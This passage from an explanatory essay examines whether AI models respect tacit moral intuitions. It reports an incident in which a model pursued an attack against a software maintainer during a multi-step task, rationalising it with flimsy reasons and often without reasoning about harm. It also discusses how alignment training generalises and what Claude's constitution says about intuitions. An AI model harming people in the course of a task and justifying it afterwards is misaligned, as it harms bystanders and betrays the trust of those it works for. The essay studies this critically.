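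Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for going ahead. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. This resembles Haidt's account of people who reach a verdict first and look for reasons afterwards, except that the model's reasons supported an action it was already pursuing. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

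The incident differs from GPT-5's help with taboos because nobody could defend the attack as respect for someone's free choice, and because the model was pursuing a difficult goal over many steps instead of answering a simple request. It shows that a model can recognise a serious wrong when asked and still commit it during a task. An agent that overlooks a stranger's interests is unlikely to stop for a more obscure objection, such as the one to eating a pet.

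### How far alignment training carries over

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They didn't test this, because doing so would require details of how Anthropic trained the model.

Anthropic's research gives mixed evidence on how far such training generalises. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the training was about other people's decisions. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

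The company's interpretability team was less optimistic half a year later. In a December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the earlier one reports the methods that worked best on particular tests, while Lindsey describes the general experience.

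Neither was about tacit intuitions, which may be especially hard to teach. A developer can train a model on the reasons against fraud and hope that it applies them to a new kind of fraud. But there may be no agreed reason against eating Clover that a developer could teach. The developer could still train the model on examples, but a model that has learned not to include pets in meal plans may not work out that it shouldn't sell a dead grandmother's dentures with the rest of her things.

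### What a developer asks a model to do with an intuition

A developer must also decide how much weight to give an unexplained aversion. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. On ethics, Anthropic asks Claude to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other rather than adopt one fixed theory, an approach philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

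An intuition doesn't need a justification to count in this process. If a principle implies that there is nothing wrong with eating the family dog, the reaction against it is some evidence that the principle is incomplete. But the principle can also override the intuition, as it has for many people who once felt disgust at interracial marriage and no longer trust that feeling. The approach leaves it to the model's judgment whether to revise the principle or set aside the intuition.

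Under the constitution, Claude is also meant to respect people's choices, including ones it would not make itself. A model that followed both guidelines could take the objection to eating a pet seriously, say so if asked, and still explain how long to cook the meat. GPT-5 behaved roughly this way, but it comes from a different company, and its behaviour is no evidence of how Claude would act.

Respecting a user's choices gives an agent less guidance when the user hasn't made one. An agent that clears out a house, plans a menu or arranges a funeral will make many small decisions that nobody reviews. It needs to predict what the people involved would mind and take that into account without being asked.
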